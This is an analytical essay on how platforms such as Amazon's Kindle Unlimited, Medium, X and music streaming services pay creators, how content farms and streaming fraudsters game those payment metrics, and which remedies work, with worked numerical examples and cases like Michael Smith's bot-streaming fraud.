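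By 2018 some romance sellers were filling their books with extra stories. Indies Unlimited's *New Amazon Rules on eBook Bonus Content* (2018) complained that these "bookstuffers" were also taking All-Star bonuses, which Amazon pays on top of the page rate, from authors who followed the rules. The article hinted that Amazon had been slow to act because the top bookstuffers spent part of their income on Amazon's ads. Amazon's *Bonus Content* now requires extra material to come at the end and make up no more than around 10% of the book. In a 300-page book, that limits the gain from stuffing to about 15 cents a reader.

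### Amazon's limits on new books

Generative AI made it easier to publish more books instead of longer ones. In September 2023 Amazon limited each publisher to three new titles a day, though Publishers Weekly quotes it as saying that it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers". In 2025 the limit became ten titles a week in each format (ebook, paperback and hardback). *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that it fell to two on 21 September 2026. Existing books are unaffected.

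The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) cites a working paper which found that monthly output had passed 300,000 by late 2025. Extra books make other books harder to find, but they dilute the fund only if subscribers read them.

Limits on how many books an account can publish work because production costs do little to restrain output. Amazon's payments cover the cost of generating a book's text once one subscriber reads 50 pages. Under the 2023 limit, one account could publish 1,095 books a year. The current limit is 104 ebooks a year, so a content farm would need 11 accounts to publish as many, and Amazon allows each person only one. The limit also slows honest authors, since one with 30 old titles needs 15 weeks to put them online.

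AI-written books earn money. In *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books*, Kalau (2026) reports that titles heavy with AI-generated text made up a fifth of the sample but only about an eighth of its sales revenue. These figures imply that the average AI-heavy title earned 57% as much as the average other title, which is a good return on a book that may have cost almost nothing to write. Kalau, however, presents them as evidence against the claim that producers of these books are quietly profiting. The figures cover only sales, and page payments could follow a different pattern.

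Kindle+, as the service is now called, has included audiobooks in the United States since October 2026. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* explains that Amazon pays once for each page a subscriber reads or hears, so it doesn't pay again when someone listens to a chapter they have already read. Authors may not give people money, gifts or bonus content in return for reading. They must also tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations, but using them doesn't disqualify a book.

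When an author enrols an ebook, its AI-voiced audiobook joins the service automatically, according to Amazon's program page. Robinson (2026), in *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*, worries that these recordings will lower what authors earn per page. Amazon has promised extra money for listening. The October fund was $67.7 million, plus $3.4 million in All-Star bonuses, according to Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's notices. Audiobooks were included for only the last 11 days of that month, so it is too early to tell whether they lower earnings per page.

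The fund has grown more than fivefold from $12 million in September 2015. The American page rate stayed between 0.42 and 0.47 cents from January 2020 to September 2022, according to *Kindle Unlimited September 2022 KDP Select Fund stays same*. Amazon seems to adjust the fund to keep the rate fairly steady. If so, Amazon bears part of the cost of padding, which gives it a reason to police page counts. Policing can also harm authors. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes some who lost their accounts and royalties with a vague explanation or none.

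### Medium's claps and reading time

Medium, a website for essays and articles, pays writers out of its members' fees. When it opened its payment program to everyone in 2017, it based pay on members' engagement, including "claps", its version of likes. Nieman Lab noted that the rules banned asking for claps, the obvious way to game the measure.

Medium later switched to reading time. In 2020 it told writers that they would earn more as members read for longer, and that it would also distribute part of each member's fee. Writers can't ask readers for reading time as easily as for claps, but the measure favours long articles, and the platform may count a forgotten browser tab as reading unless it checks for scrolling.

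Reading time also can't show whether a person wrote the article. A 2,500-word essay costs less than a cent to generate, so one reader might cover the cost. In 2024 Medium excluded AI-generated stories from payment, according to Dataconomy (2024), but still let writers use AI to make their prose clearer or to write in a second language. It had already stopped distributing fully AI-generated stories beyond the writer's own network. Medium can enforce the payment rule only on stories it recognises as AI-generated.

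### Returning viewers

A platform could instead pay for viewers who choose to come back, as a proxy for lasting value. For example, it could count the people who watch the same creator in at least two different weeks of a month. This should hurt content farms that depend on one-off hits, because someone who enjoyed a picture of a train made of leaves has little reason to look for the account that posted it.

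The easiest way to game a payment for return visits is to end each episode partway through the story. A content farm could also program bots to return every week, or post a daily horoscope. The platform would have to count only deliberate visits, since otherwise the ranking algorithm could create "returning" viewers by showing them the same account again. Even then, the measure hurts newcomers and creators who solve a problem once, since a viewer who has fixed a boiler with the help of a good video should have no need to return.

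### Why effort moves to whatever the platform measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task, a bonus for that task also discourages work on the others, because each hour spent on them now means giving up part of the bonus.

Suppose a video creator has ten hours a week to divide between making a gripping opening and checking facts. Viewers respond to the opening but can't see the checking. Without payment, the creator takes enough pride in the work to spend four hours checking facts. If the platform starts paying per view, an hour on the opening earns money while an hour of checking still earns nothing, so the creator may cut checking to one hour. Doubling the rate reduces checking further. If accuracy matters enough, the best policy can be to pay a fixed sum that doesn't depend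 on views.

This assumes that the tasks compete for the same time or energy. If research also gives the creator better material for the opening, payment per view can improve both. On Sina, payment coincided with longer posts and more pictures, perhaps because readers could see both and rewarded them with visits.

A fixed payment also relies on creators who do some good work for its own sake. A content farm would collect the money and post the minimum, so fixed payments suit creators the platform has selected and can drop. A program open to any account with enough followers has to either check each applicant closely or rely on measured results despite their faults.

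### How clickbait and quality can rise together

Immorlica and colleagues model creators who compete with both quality and tricks. Each creator makes one item and gets a fixed reward whenever the platform shows it to someone. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks raise it more for the same cost. Viewers like quality, dislike tricks and differ in how much trickery they tolerate. They refuse any item that would leave them worse off than not watching. The platform shows each viewer the item with the highest expected engagement among those the viewer would accept.

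In equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing strategy alone, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality, because creators who add tricks have to raise quality to keep viewers from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues found the same positive correlation in Twitter data. Clickbait is therefore an unreliable sign of low quality.

More surprisingly, they find that average quality can fall when tricks become more expensive. In a simplified version, the reward is $1 and a unit of quality costs $1. Viewers accept one unit of tricks for each unit of quality, and both add equally to engagement. If tricks are free, competition can push a creator to spend the whole dollar on one unit of quality. If a unit of tricks costs 50 cents, the same dollar buys only two thirds of a unit of each.

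Viewers don't benefit when tricks are free, because in this example the tricks cancel out all the benefit of the quality. If a unit of tricks cost more than $1, creators would abandon tricks and spend everything on quality. Immorlica and colleagues rule out that case by assuming that tricks are always the cheaper way to gain engagement. Their result is therefore a warning about mild penalties, which creators accept while continuing to use tricks, but it doesn't apply to penalties that make tricks unprofitable.

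In the model, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because creators respond to the ranking. Ranking by engagement can even leave viewers worse off than choosing at random among the items they would accept. Ranking by quality is an idealized benchmark, since no platform can observe quality directly.

The model describes established creators better than it describes farms. In the model, each creator makes one item, and viewers can judge an item before they watch it. In a feed that plays the next clip automatically, a farm can earn a counted view before the viewer has judged the clip, so its tricks can work even when the clip is poor.

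### Paying for satisfaction

A platform can survey viewers about value instead of inferring it from their behaviour. It could show one question ("Were you glad to have seen this?") after a random sample of views and adjust the pay per thousand views by the share who say yes.

A platform needs about 400 answers to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. The usual margin of error, in percentage points, is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of answers. If the platform surveys one view in 100 and one person in ten replies, it gets one answer per thousand views. The margins for the smallest samples are only a rough guide.

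| What the platform rates | Views | Answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the example farm's videos | 5,000 | 5 | ±44 points |
| A small creator's month | 20,000 | 20 | ±22 points |
| One of the farm's 20 accounts, for a month | 1.5 million | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |

Surveys can therefore rate a farm's accounts accurately, but not its individual videos or a small creator's output for a month. To keep small creators' pay from swinging widely, the platform can add 100 imaginary answers to each account's results, set at the platform's average approval rate. If that average is 70%, a small creator with 18 positive answers out of 20 scores 73% instead of 90%. A farm account with 40% approval across many more answers scores 42%.

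But a new account would start at 70%, so the farm could drop each account once its real score began to show. Attaching the score to the person who receives the money would make this harder. Starting every new account below average would also help, but it would penalize honest newcomers.

Survey answers can also mislead. A survey shown only at the end of a video misses everyone who disliked it and left early, so the platform should sample from all views. People may enjoy a kitten video more than an accurate report on a war, so the platform should compare each item with others on the same subject. Surveys also count the satisfaction of viewers the creator has fooled. Someone who congratulates an AI-generated child on a painting, for example, would presumably be glad to have seen it. Asking some viewers again after telling them how the item was made would help, but it would cost more.

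Random sampling makes manipulation harder because a creator doesn't know whom the platform will ask. Bots can still have a large effect if they always answer. Suppose bots make up 2% of a farm's views and the platform sends 1,000 surveys. Twenty go to bots, which all answer yes, and 980 go to people, of whom 98 answer. The bots supply 17% of the answers and raise the farm's approval from 40% to 50%. A rival could also use bots to lower an honest creator's score. The platform should survey only established accounts and treat an unusually high response rate as a possible sign of bots.

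Even an accurate approval score may not make a content farm unprofitable. If pay is proportional to approval, a farm at 42% on a platform that averages 70% gets 60% of the normal rate. The example farm's revenue falls from $3,000 to $1,800, which still leaves $1,200 before account costs. To make the farm unprofitable, the platform would have to stop paying creators below some minimum approval, such as 50%. It should apply the minimum only after about 400 answers, because with 20, a creator whose true approval is 70% would fall below 50% by chance about one month in 60.

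### The units compared

Combining units forces a farm to fake several things at once, but also makes payments harder for honest creators to predict. Each remedy below limits one abuse and leaves others open.

| Unit of payment | Typical abuse | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | Posting as often as possible | Limit the number of paid items per account |
| Clicks | False or exaggerated headlines | Count a click only if the reader stays |
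| Replies | Provocation, deliberate mistakes, bought comments | Leave replies out of the payment formula |
| Minutes watched | Padding, delayed answers, background noise | Multiply by the share completed; stop counting when nobody seems to be there |
| Share completed | Very short or looping clips | Set a minimum length and count the first viewing only |
| Pages read | Stuffed books, skipped pages, bulk publishing | Count pages the reader spent time on; limit bonus material and new titles |
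| Returning viewers | Cliffhangers, daily filler, bots that return | Count deliberate visits by established accounts |
| Survey answers | Bots, pleasing deceptions, fresh accounts | Sample at random, require enough answers, and score the person who is paid |

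## X's payments for engagement, 2023 to 2026

X has changed what it bases creator payments on twice since they began in 2023, and has repeatedly patched the rules. It first paid creators based on ads shown among the replies to their posts, then on engagement from its paying subscribers, and from January 2026 on views in those subscribers' main feed. In September 2026 it closed the program and opened a stricter one.

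### Ads among the replies

The first payments went out in July 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. To qualify, creators had to subscribe to its paid plan, now called Premium, and have at least 5 million impressions in each of the previous three months. They received a share of the revenue from ads shown in the replies to their posts, according to Tech Newsday's *Twitter announces new ad revenue sharing program for creators* (2023). X later lowered the threshold to 5 million impressions over the three months combined.

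X paid creators only for ads shown in the replies to their posts, so a reader who didn't open the replies earned the author nothing. BGR's *Twitter Finally Started Paying Creators* (2023) argued that this rewarded outrage, because people who come to join or watch a quarrel see more ads.

Impressions were a poor predictor of income. Fortune (2024) reports that the YouTuber Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast) received $263,000 for a video with 156 million impressions, or about $1.69 per thousand. Another creator reported receiving $102.57 for 30 million impressions, or about a third of a cent per thousand. Fortune attributes part of the gap to format, because most creators on X post text or short clips.

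Some accounts sought views by replying to other people's posts. In Japan they became known as "impression zombies", and after the earthquake of January 2024 some of them posted fake rescue requests. For *Impression Zombies*, Uehara and Murayama (2026) collected 9,909 replies to 101 very popular Japanese posts in July 2024. Annotators judged that 44% of the replies came from zombies because they were irrelevant to the post or read like machine output. Zombie accounts less than 500 days old averaged 87 posts a day, compared with 14 for ordinary accounts of the same age.

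Uehara and Murayama suspect that operators created many of these zombie accounts to earn money, because 25% of them were created around or after the program's launch, compared with 18% of ordinary users' accounts. The other three quarters are older than the program, though their operators may have bought or repurposed them. The researchers had no payment records. They also treated the paid blue checkmark as one sign of a zombie, so they can't tell from their data whether zombies were more likely than other users to qualify for payment.

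### False claims and Community Notes

On the day the payments began, Kaplan and Gogarty (2023), in *Right-wing misinformers and bad actors have already earned tens of thousands*, counted more than $80,000 paid to nine people known for spreading misinformation. The money was for posts made before anyone had been paid, although Musk had announced the program in February. The count provides little evidence of what these people would have posted without the program.

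X made its first fix to the payment scheme in October 2023, when it stopped paying for posts that Community Notes had corrected. Community Notes lets volunteers propose a correction, which X displays only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Musk said the aim was to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism" (Fortune, 2023).

The fix worked only when a post received a note, and often none appeared. That same month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, checked 250 of the most popular posts promoting false or unsubstantiated claims about the war between Israel and Hamas. Only 32% had a note, according to *Musk's X fuels monetisation of wartime misinformation*, an article from the news agency AFP published by Free Malaysia Today. The other 170 posts could still earn money if their authors belonged to the program.

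In the same article, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate says that influencers deliberately provoke anger on X to get more visibility and revenue. AFP's main example is Jackson Hinkle, an American influencer whose false war posts drew millions of views. In August 2023, Hinkle disclosed a $1,693 payment from the ad program, but the war began two months later, so the payment can't have been for posts about the war. The Center roughly estimated that he also made at least $3,000 a month from paying subscribers, and the Community Notes rule didn't affect that income.

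Even a study that followed creators before and after they joined the payment scheme would have trouble isolating the effect of the money, because creators had to buy Premium to be paid, and Premium also increased their reach. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the ranking code X released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying accounts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else.

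There seems to be no before-and-after study of X's payments. *Impact of Financial Incentives on the Spread of Disinformation*, which set out to examine the program, described the effect of such rewards on disinformation as unexplored. The nearest evidence comes from *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024), which compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after TikTok began paying for videos longer than a minute. The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103, while the share of conspiracy videos stayed stable. Without a comparison group this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that payment can change the form of posts without making them less true.

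### Paying for subscribers' attention

On 8 November 2024, X stopped basing creators' pay on ads in replies and began basing it on engagement by Premium users. It promised creators up to 25% of Premium subscription revenue, according to *X pay premium users engage with each other* (2024). For an $8 monthly subscription, that is at most $2 per subscriber each month.

Requiring a paid subscription for replies to count made fake engagement by bots more expensive. If a ring of subscribers engaged only with each other and the pool consisted of their own fees, each would pay $8 and get back $2 on average, so the ring could profit only from other subscribers' fees. But an angry reply from a real subscriber still counted as much as a thoughtful one.

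In January 2026, X removed replies from the calculation of creators' pay. X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) announced that pay would depend on how often Premium users saw a post in their Home Timeline, the main feed. Views by subscribers on more expensive plans counted for more, and X said it might give extra weight to long articles. X also said it had more than doubled the payment pool, and offered $1 million for the best article by an American user, which it planned to judge primarily by the same feed views.

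Replies could still affect income indirectly. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) describes creators who post provocative opinions about marriage or tribalism because each angry reply helps a post get more views. If the ranking algorithm promotes posts that get more replies, creators still have much of the same reason to provoke people after replies are removed from the payment formula.

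Techpoint Africa also reports that people were selling courses on earning from X for as little as 3,000 naira, or about $2. The courses taught creators to form groups that reply to each other's posts, upload more than 100 stolen videos a day and label every post as urgent. This is better evidence that the payments caused the behavior than a list of offenders X paid, because the courses presented these methods as a way to earn money from X. It doesn't show how many people followed the advice, or how much they would have posted to provoke others without payment.

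In February, many Nigerian creators who expected hundreds of dollars found that X had frozen their payouts. Techpoint Africa says that Grok, X's AI model, had flagged nearly 80% of the country's creators for manipulating engagement, but gives no source for the figure. If the figure is right, either manipulation was very widespread or Grok flagged many honest people. X would have to check a random sample of the flagged accounts by hand to find out which.

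X paid about $8.50 per million views by Premium users, or 0.85 cents per thousand, roughly a twelfth of the example farm's rate on Shorts. At that rate, a creator needs about 940,000 such views a month to recover an $8 subscription.

### AI videos of war

On 3 March 2026, days after war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, X announced penalties for creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them. A first offence suspends a creator's payments for 90 days, and a second ends them permanently. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company would find violations through Community Notes and metadata that AI tools leave in their files.

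Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) points out that the rule covers only AI videos of armed conflict posted by creators in the payment program. It does not cover old footage or video game clips, which people also passed off as the war. 404 Media (2026) notes that the rule ends payment but does not stop anyone from sharing the videos.

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, an Indicator newsletter, examined Community Notes from the first days of the war. They found 11 posts with a visible note about unlabelled or misleading AI images or video, which had over 36 million views in total. Another 38 proposed notes on unlabelled AI posts had too few ratings to appear, and those posts had 47 million views. If X relies only on visible notes, posts with more than half the views in this sample would escape the penalty.

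All the accounts with a visible note had a blue checkmark, so the newsletter concludes that they were eligible for payment. But the checkmark was only one of the requirements.

Replaceable accounts weaken the penalty further. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. If he had posted one fake from each, and visible notes had caught 11 in every 49 as in the Indicator sample, he would have lost payment on about seven accounts and kept it on 24, so finding the operator was more effective than relying on notes.

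A week after the announcement, AFP's fact-checkers were still finding AI videos of the war, many from accounts with a checkmark. Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026) reports that X didn't respond when AFP asked how many accounts it had demonetized. The rule never required removal, so a fake that stays online isn't evidence that X paid for it. Without X's figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rule failed to deter people or whether most of the fakes came from accounts it didn't cover.

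The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found two coordinated networks that posted false and AI-generated material in Iran's favour (*How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda*, 2026). The 41 accounts it recorded drew about 1.14 billion views in the war's first month. Many had bought Premium only in February or March that year. ISD says it is unclear whether the operators were motivated by money or politics.

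At $8.50 per million, those views would have earned about $9,700, or less than $240 an account, if they had all come from Premium users in the main feed. Fewer than 1% of X's users subscribe, so the accounts probably earned far less, unless they were paid much more per view than Techpoint Africa's figure implies. Payment alone seems a weak explanation for networks of this size.

### The local-audience rule that Musk stopped

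Later in March, X planned to give more weight to views from a creator's own region. This would have reduced the income of people who post about American politics from abroad. X had exposed their accounts a few months earlier by showing where they were based.

It would also have hurt honest creators with an international audience. A Nigerian musician with fans in London or a scientist in a small country with readers abroad could have lost income. Creators complained, and Musk paused the change on 25 March. Social Media Today says he dropped it after some of his favourite users objected.

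X therefore has no results from this rule. The location labels may have achieved part of the same aim without changing anyone's pay. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) reports that the labels made such accounts less active.

### Copied posts and bait

In April, X cut payments by 60% for aggregators, which are accounts that mostly repost other people's material. It also permanently reduced payments to accounts that used bait such as "BREAKING" on every post. Bier said X would not restrict these accounts' speech or reach, but that "we will not compensate for manipulation of the program or our users".

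A 60% cut leaves copying profitable if a copy costs almost nothing to make. An aggregator that earned $500 a month still gets $200 for the same work, and can try to make up the difference by posting more. The cut matters much more to a news account that employs people to select and check what it reposts.

TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argued that X was punishing behaviour its own program had encouraged. It also faulted X for not defining clickbait, not saying whether the deduction applied to a post or a whole account, and not explaining how to appeal. A newsroom covering a war may have good reason to write "BREAKING" several times a day, but couldn't tell from the announcement whether doing so would reduce its payouts.

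MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts* reports that X also began looking for the original creators of copied posts so that it could give them part of the revenue. In July X extended this to copied text and to copies with added watermarks or introductions. It now credited a copy's counted views to the person who first uploaded the original. This is a stronger fix than a percentage cut because the copier earns nothing from the copy and the person whose post was copied gets paid. It can still reward the wrong person if the first person to upload a video to X took it from another platform.

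Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment period, and that the changes would return more than $1 million to original creators. If both figures refer to the same period, the average stolen post had been earning about 67 cents, more than a single video from the example farm earned. Social Media Today reported that payouts to aggregators had fallen by about 80% since the start of the year. This drop shows that X applied its penalties, but not that people copied less. The 1.5 million stolen posts suggest that many people kept copying, though better detection would also raise the count.

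The July rules also penalized requests for engagement. Anyone who made three or more, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose their place in the program and could be suspended from X. X would use Grok to find violations. This rule is easier to enforce than one against clickbait because the request appears in the text, but it doesn't cover creators who get replies by insulting people.

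### Original Content Rewards

On 7 August 2026, X stopped accepting new members into its revenue sharing program and announced that the program would close a month later. According to *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026), a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, X's Allegra Jacchia wrote that the old program "had reached a point where its incentives were misaligned". Jacchia said X could have kept adding rules and exceptions but had decided to start again.

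The replacement program opened on 8 September. The table compares its terms with the old program's final terms, as given in X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* and *Original Content Rewards Program*.

| | Old program at its close | Original Content Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Views needed to join | 5 million from any users in three months | 500,000 from verified users on the Home Timeline in 90 days, excluding views of replies |
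| Followers needed | 500 verified | 500 verified |
| What affects pay | Verified users' Home Timeline views, the viewer's plan and the format | One view per Premium user per post, on the Home Timeline, with at least half the post visible |
| Copied posts | Views credited to the original uploader | Not eligible |

Members of the old program had to apply again, and X refuses those whose payments it had paused for a violation. It promises a decision within three business days and allows one appeal. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators*, X also requires proof of identity and since September has paid American creators only through X Money, its own payment service.

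X still pays for commentary on other people's work if it adds a real perspective. It doesn't pay for compilations, lightly edited copies, or posts devoted to earning money on X. The last exclusion removes one way for course sellers to advertise. A post also earns nothing if it is misleading or has a Community Note rated helpful. The Community Note rule has the same weakness as in 2023. A 2025 Bloomberg analysis, cited by Social Media Today, found that X displays fewer than 10% of submitted notes.

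Posts "created or posted using automated means" are also ineligible. Social Media Today says this might cover AI-generated images and video, but X doesn't say so. The rule against undisclosed AI war videos is still in effect, and it would make little sense if X intended to ban every AI user from the program.

The new threshold is lower for creators who get more than a tenth of their impressions from verified users in the main feed, and higher for everyone else. OpenTweet (2026), a vendor of posting tools, tells its customers that few views may count for accounts that built their audience in reply threads.

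Suppose the example farm posts text on X instead of videos on YouTube, and each of its 20 accounts gets 4.5 million views in 90 days. Each account would just have missed the old threshold, but it meets the new one if 11% of its views come from Premium users in the main feed. At $8.50 per million Premium views, the farm would earn about $28 a month from all 20 accounts and pay $160 for their subscriptions, so it would lose money even if the posts cost nothing to produce.

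The subscription fee does more to stop this farm than the originality rules do, but it also deters honest beginners. At that rate, a beginner with 500,000 counted views in 90 days would earn $4.25 and pay $24 for Premium. X also pays out only when the balance reaches $30, which would take about 3.5 million views. These sums depend on the rate, which X doesn't publish for the new program. At ten times the old rate, the farm would earn about $283 a month and make a profit.

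Counting one view per subscriber stops creators from earning more when the same account reloads a post. Requiring half the post to be visible excludes posts that barely appear on screen. Neither condition measures whether anyone read the post. A subscriber who scrolls past an insult counts as much as one who spends ten minutes on an article. In January, X considered giving articles extra weight, but it didn't mention this in the new rules.

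### Whether the new program fixes the incentives

X argues that copying and bait were the problem, and that under the new program creators will concentrate on bringing new material to the platform. Jacchia told Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (2026) that the aim was to "focus on quality over quantity". Critics object to paying by impressions at all, which the new program still does. Brookings argues that paying this way gives people a direct financial reason to produce sensational content. An original lie that provokes subscribers and never gets a visible note can meet X's automated checks and earn as much as an honest report with the same audience.

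The critics are right about the incentive, but its effect depends on how much X pays and whose posts the algorithm shows. A few dollars a month can hardly influence what the owner of a small account posts, but the payments may matter a lot to someone who gets millions of views from subscribers or lives where $200 is a good month's income.

X's fixes have also cost people income they relied on. Some of them were copying other people's work, but the account freezes in Nigeria and the vague clickbait rule probably affected others who weren't. Techpoint Africa notes that many Nigerian creators have few other ways to earn money online. X also needs to keep its creators. By its own account, about 20% of its users produce all the content, and daily posts fell from 500 million in 2023 to about 350 million in May 2026. That decline came before the new program, and X has not said how much of it was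 in original posts, replies or reposts.

X seems to have published nothing since September about how many creators it admitted, what they earned or whether copying declined. In late November, *X Original Content Rewards* (Akdogan, 2026) still explained the rules to creators but reported no results. X opened the program gradually to existing members. If it chose the order at random, it could have compared the creators it had admitted with those still waiting.

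Some of the first new posts on X may have been made for other platforms. An executive at NowThis Media told Digiday that media companies would probably start posting on X again because it is "low lift" and brings in extra revenue. X's rules exclude videos taken from another platform only when someone other than the creator reposts them, so a company can earn money on X by uploading videos it has already published elsewhere.

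## Dividing the money and limiting streaming fraud

A platform can use its counts of plays or views to pay creators by pro-rata division, which shares out a single pool, or by per-user division, which splits each subscriber's fee separately. It can also divide a fixed fund or let fans pay creators directly. Most of the evidence comes from music streaming, where subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and people have faked plays on a large scale.

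The first two rules work like this:

pro-rata payment = total payout × (the creator's plays ÷ all plays)

per-user payment = the sum, over all subscribers, of: payout from that subscriber's fee × (their plays of the creator ÷ all their plays)

Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each and the platform passes all of it on to artists. One plays 900 tracks, all by artist A, and the other plays 100, all by artist B. Pro-rata division gives A $18 and B $2, while per-user division gives each $10. If both subscribers played the same number of tracks, both rules would give each artist $10.

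### What one bot can take

Suppose a hundred subscribers pay $10 each and play 100 tracks each. A farm opens one more account, pays its $10, and has software play the farm's own tracks 10,000 times. That account makes up half of all plays.

| | Pro-rata | Per-user |
|---|---|---|
| Farm's income if the platform pays out all $1,010 | $505 | $10 |
| Honest artists' income in that case | $505 | $1,000 |
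| Farm's income if the platform pays out two thirds | $336.67 | $6.67 |
| Farm's profit in that case, after the $10 fee | +$326.67 | −$3.33 |

Two thirds is the more realistic payout. It is the share that Spotify claims to pass on, according to Fuqua School of Business' *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*

Under per-user division, a bot can't return more than its own subscription fee, however much it plays. Under pro-rata division, this bot recovers its fee at about 150 plays a month, 50% more than an ordinary subscriber plays, and everything beyond that is profit. Counting at most 300 plays a month from each account would cut the farm's profit from about $327 to $10, but the farm could open more accounts, and artists whose real fans listen all day would lose income too.

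Real fans can exploit the same weakness. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, recounts how the band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks, *Sleepify*, and asked fans to stream it while they slept. Pro-rata division let the fans direct other subscribers' money to the band, whereas per-user division would have limited them to their own.

### Who pays for a farm's views

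A farm with real viewers also takes money from someone, and who loses depends on how the platform sets the total payout. Suppose a fixed fund of $90,000 pays for 100 million views, or $0.90 per thousand, and a farm then gets 25 million views.

| | Total paid | Rate per thousand | Honest creators get | Farm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the farm | $90,000 | $0.90 | $90,000 | – |
| Fixed fund, farm adds views | $90,000 | $0.72 | $72,000 | $18,000 |
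| Fixed fund, farm displaces honest views | $90,000 | $0.90 | $67,500 | $22,500 |
| Advertising pool, added views earn the usual ad revenue | $112,500 | $0.90 | $90,000 | $22,500 |
| Advertising pool, added views earn half the usual ad revenue | $101,250 | $0.81 | $81,000 | $20,250 |

Displacement costs honest creators more than dilution does, but it doesn't change the rate paid per thousand streams, so a platform that tracks only that rate would miss it.

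An advertising pool grows with viewing, so advertisers pay for the farm's added views. This protects honest creators only partly. If advertisers pay less to appear beside the farm's videos, honest creators cover part of the shortfall, and if the farm's views replace honest ones, the pool doesn't grow. A subscription pool is more like a fixed fund, because a subscriber who plays twice as many tracks still pays the same fee.

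A platform could instead guarantee a fixed rate per thousand streams, much as Amazon seems to keep its page rate steady, but then there would be no limit on how much it might pay for farmed streams.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran bots on a much larger scale. He uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time to play them, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (Novaknown, 2026) puts his royalties from Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music at $8,091,843.64, for billions of plays.

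The bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If Smith was running all 10,000 accounts, that is about 8,100 plays each, or 270 a day. At three minutes a track, each account would have streamed for more than 13 hours a day, which is a lot, but a shop might play that much.

If "billions" means at least two billion, Smith earned no more than 0.4 cents a play. At 0.3 cents, an account with 8,100 plays a month would earn about $24, more than twice the $10 subscription fee. Under per-user division with a two-thirds payout, the same account would earn at most $6.67, so Smith would have lost money on every account.

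Smith's income came from bot plays, and AI helped to hide them by supplying many songs to spread them across. A billion plays of one song would attract attention, but divided among 200,000 songs they come to only 5,000 each. Generating that many songs at Google's current price of 8 cents each would cost $16,000, or about 0.2% of what Smith collected.

According to Novaknown, which links to the court documents, a music distributor (a company that delivers artists' tracks to streaming services) flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018. The payments continued for years. Under pro-rata division, a streaming service has little financial reason to act quickly in such cases, because it keeps its usual share of the bot accounts' subscription fees while other artists bear the loss. That doesn't show that any service deliberately ignored the fraud.

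Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). He also has to return the $8 million (Stereogum, *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case*, 2026). The sentence may deter people whom American prosecutors can reach, but a smaller operator abroad could reasonably expect no one to pursue them.

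### AI music on Deezer and Spotify

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. According to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Those tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it pays no royalties on plays it detects as fake.

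If the 85% figure is right, people's real plays of AI music make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. The flood of uploads has barely changed what people hear there. But Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so a service that recommended them might see a much larger share.

Deezer concludes that people upload AI music mainly to commit fraud. The figures don't establish this, because they are for plays, not uploaders. A few operators with bots could produce most of the plays even if thousands of hobbyists were uploading songs that almost nobody hears. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if they see AI music as a fraud problem.

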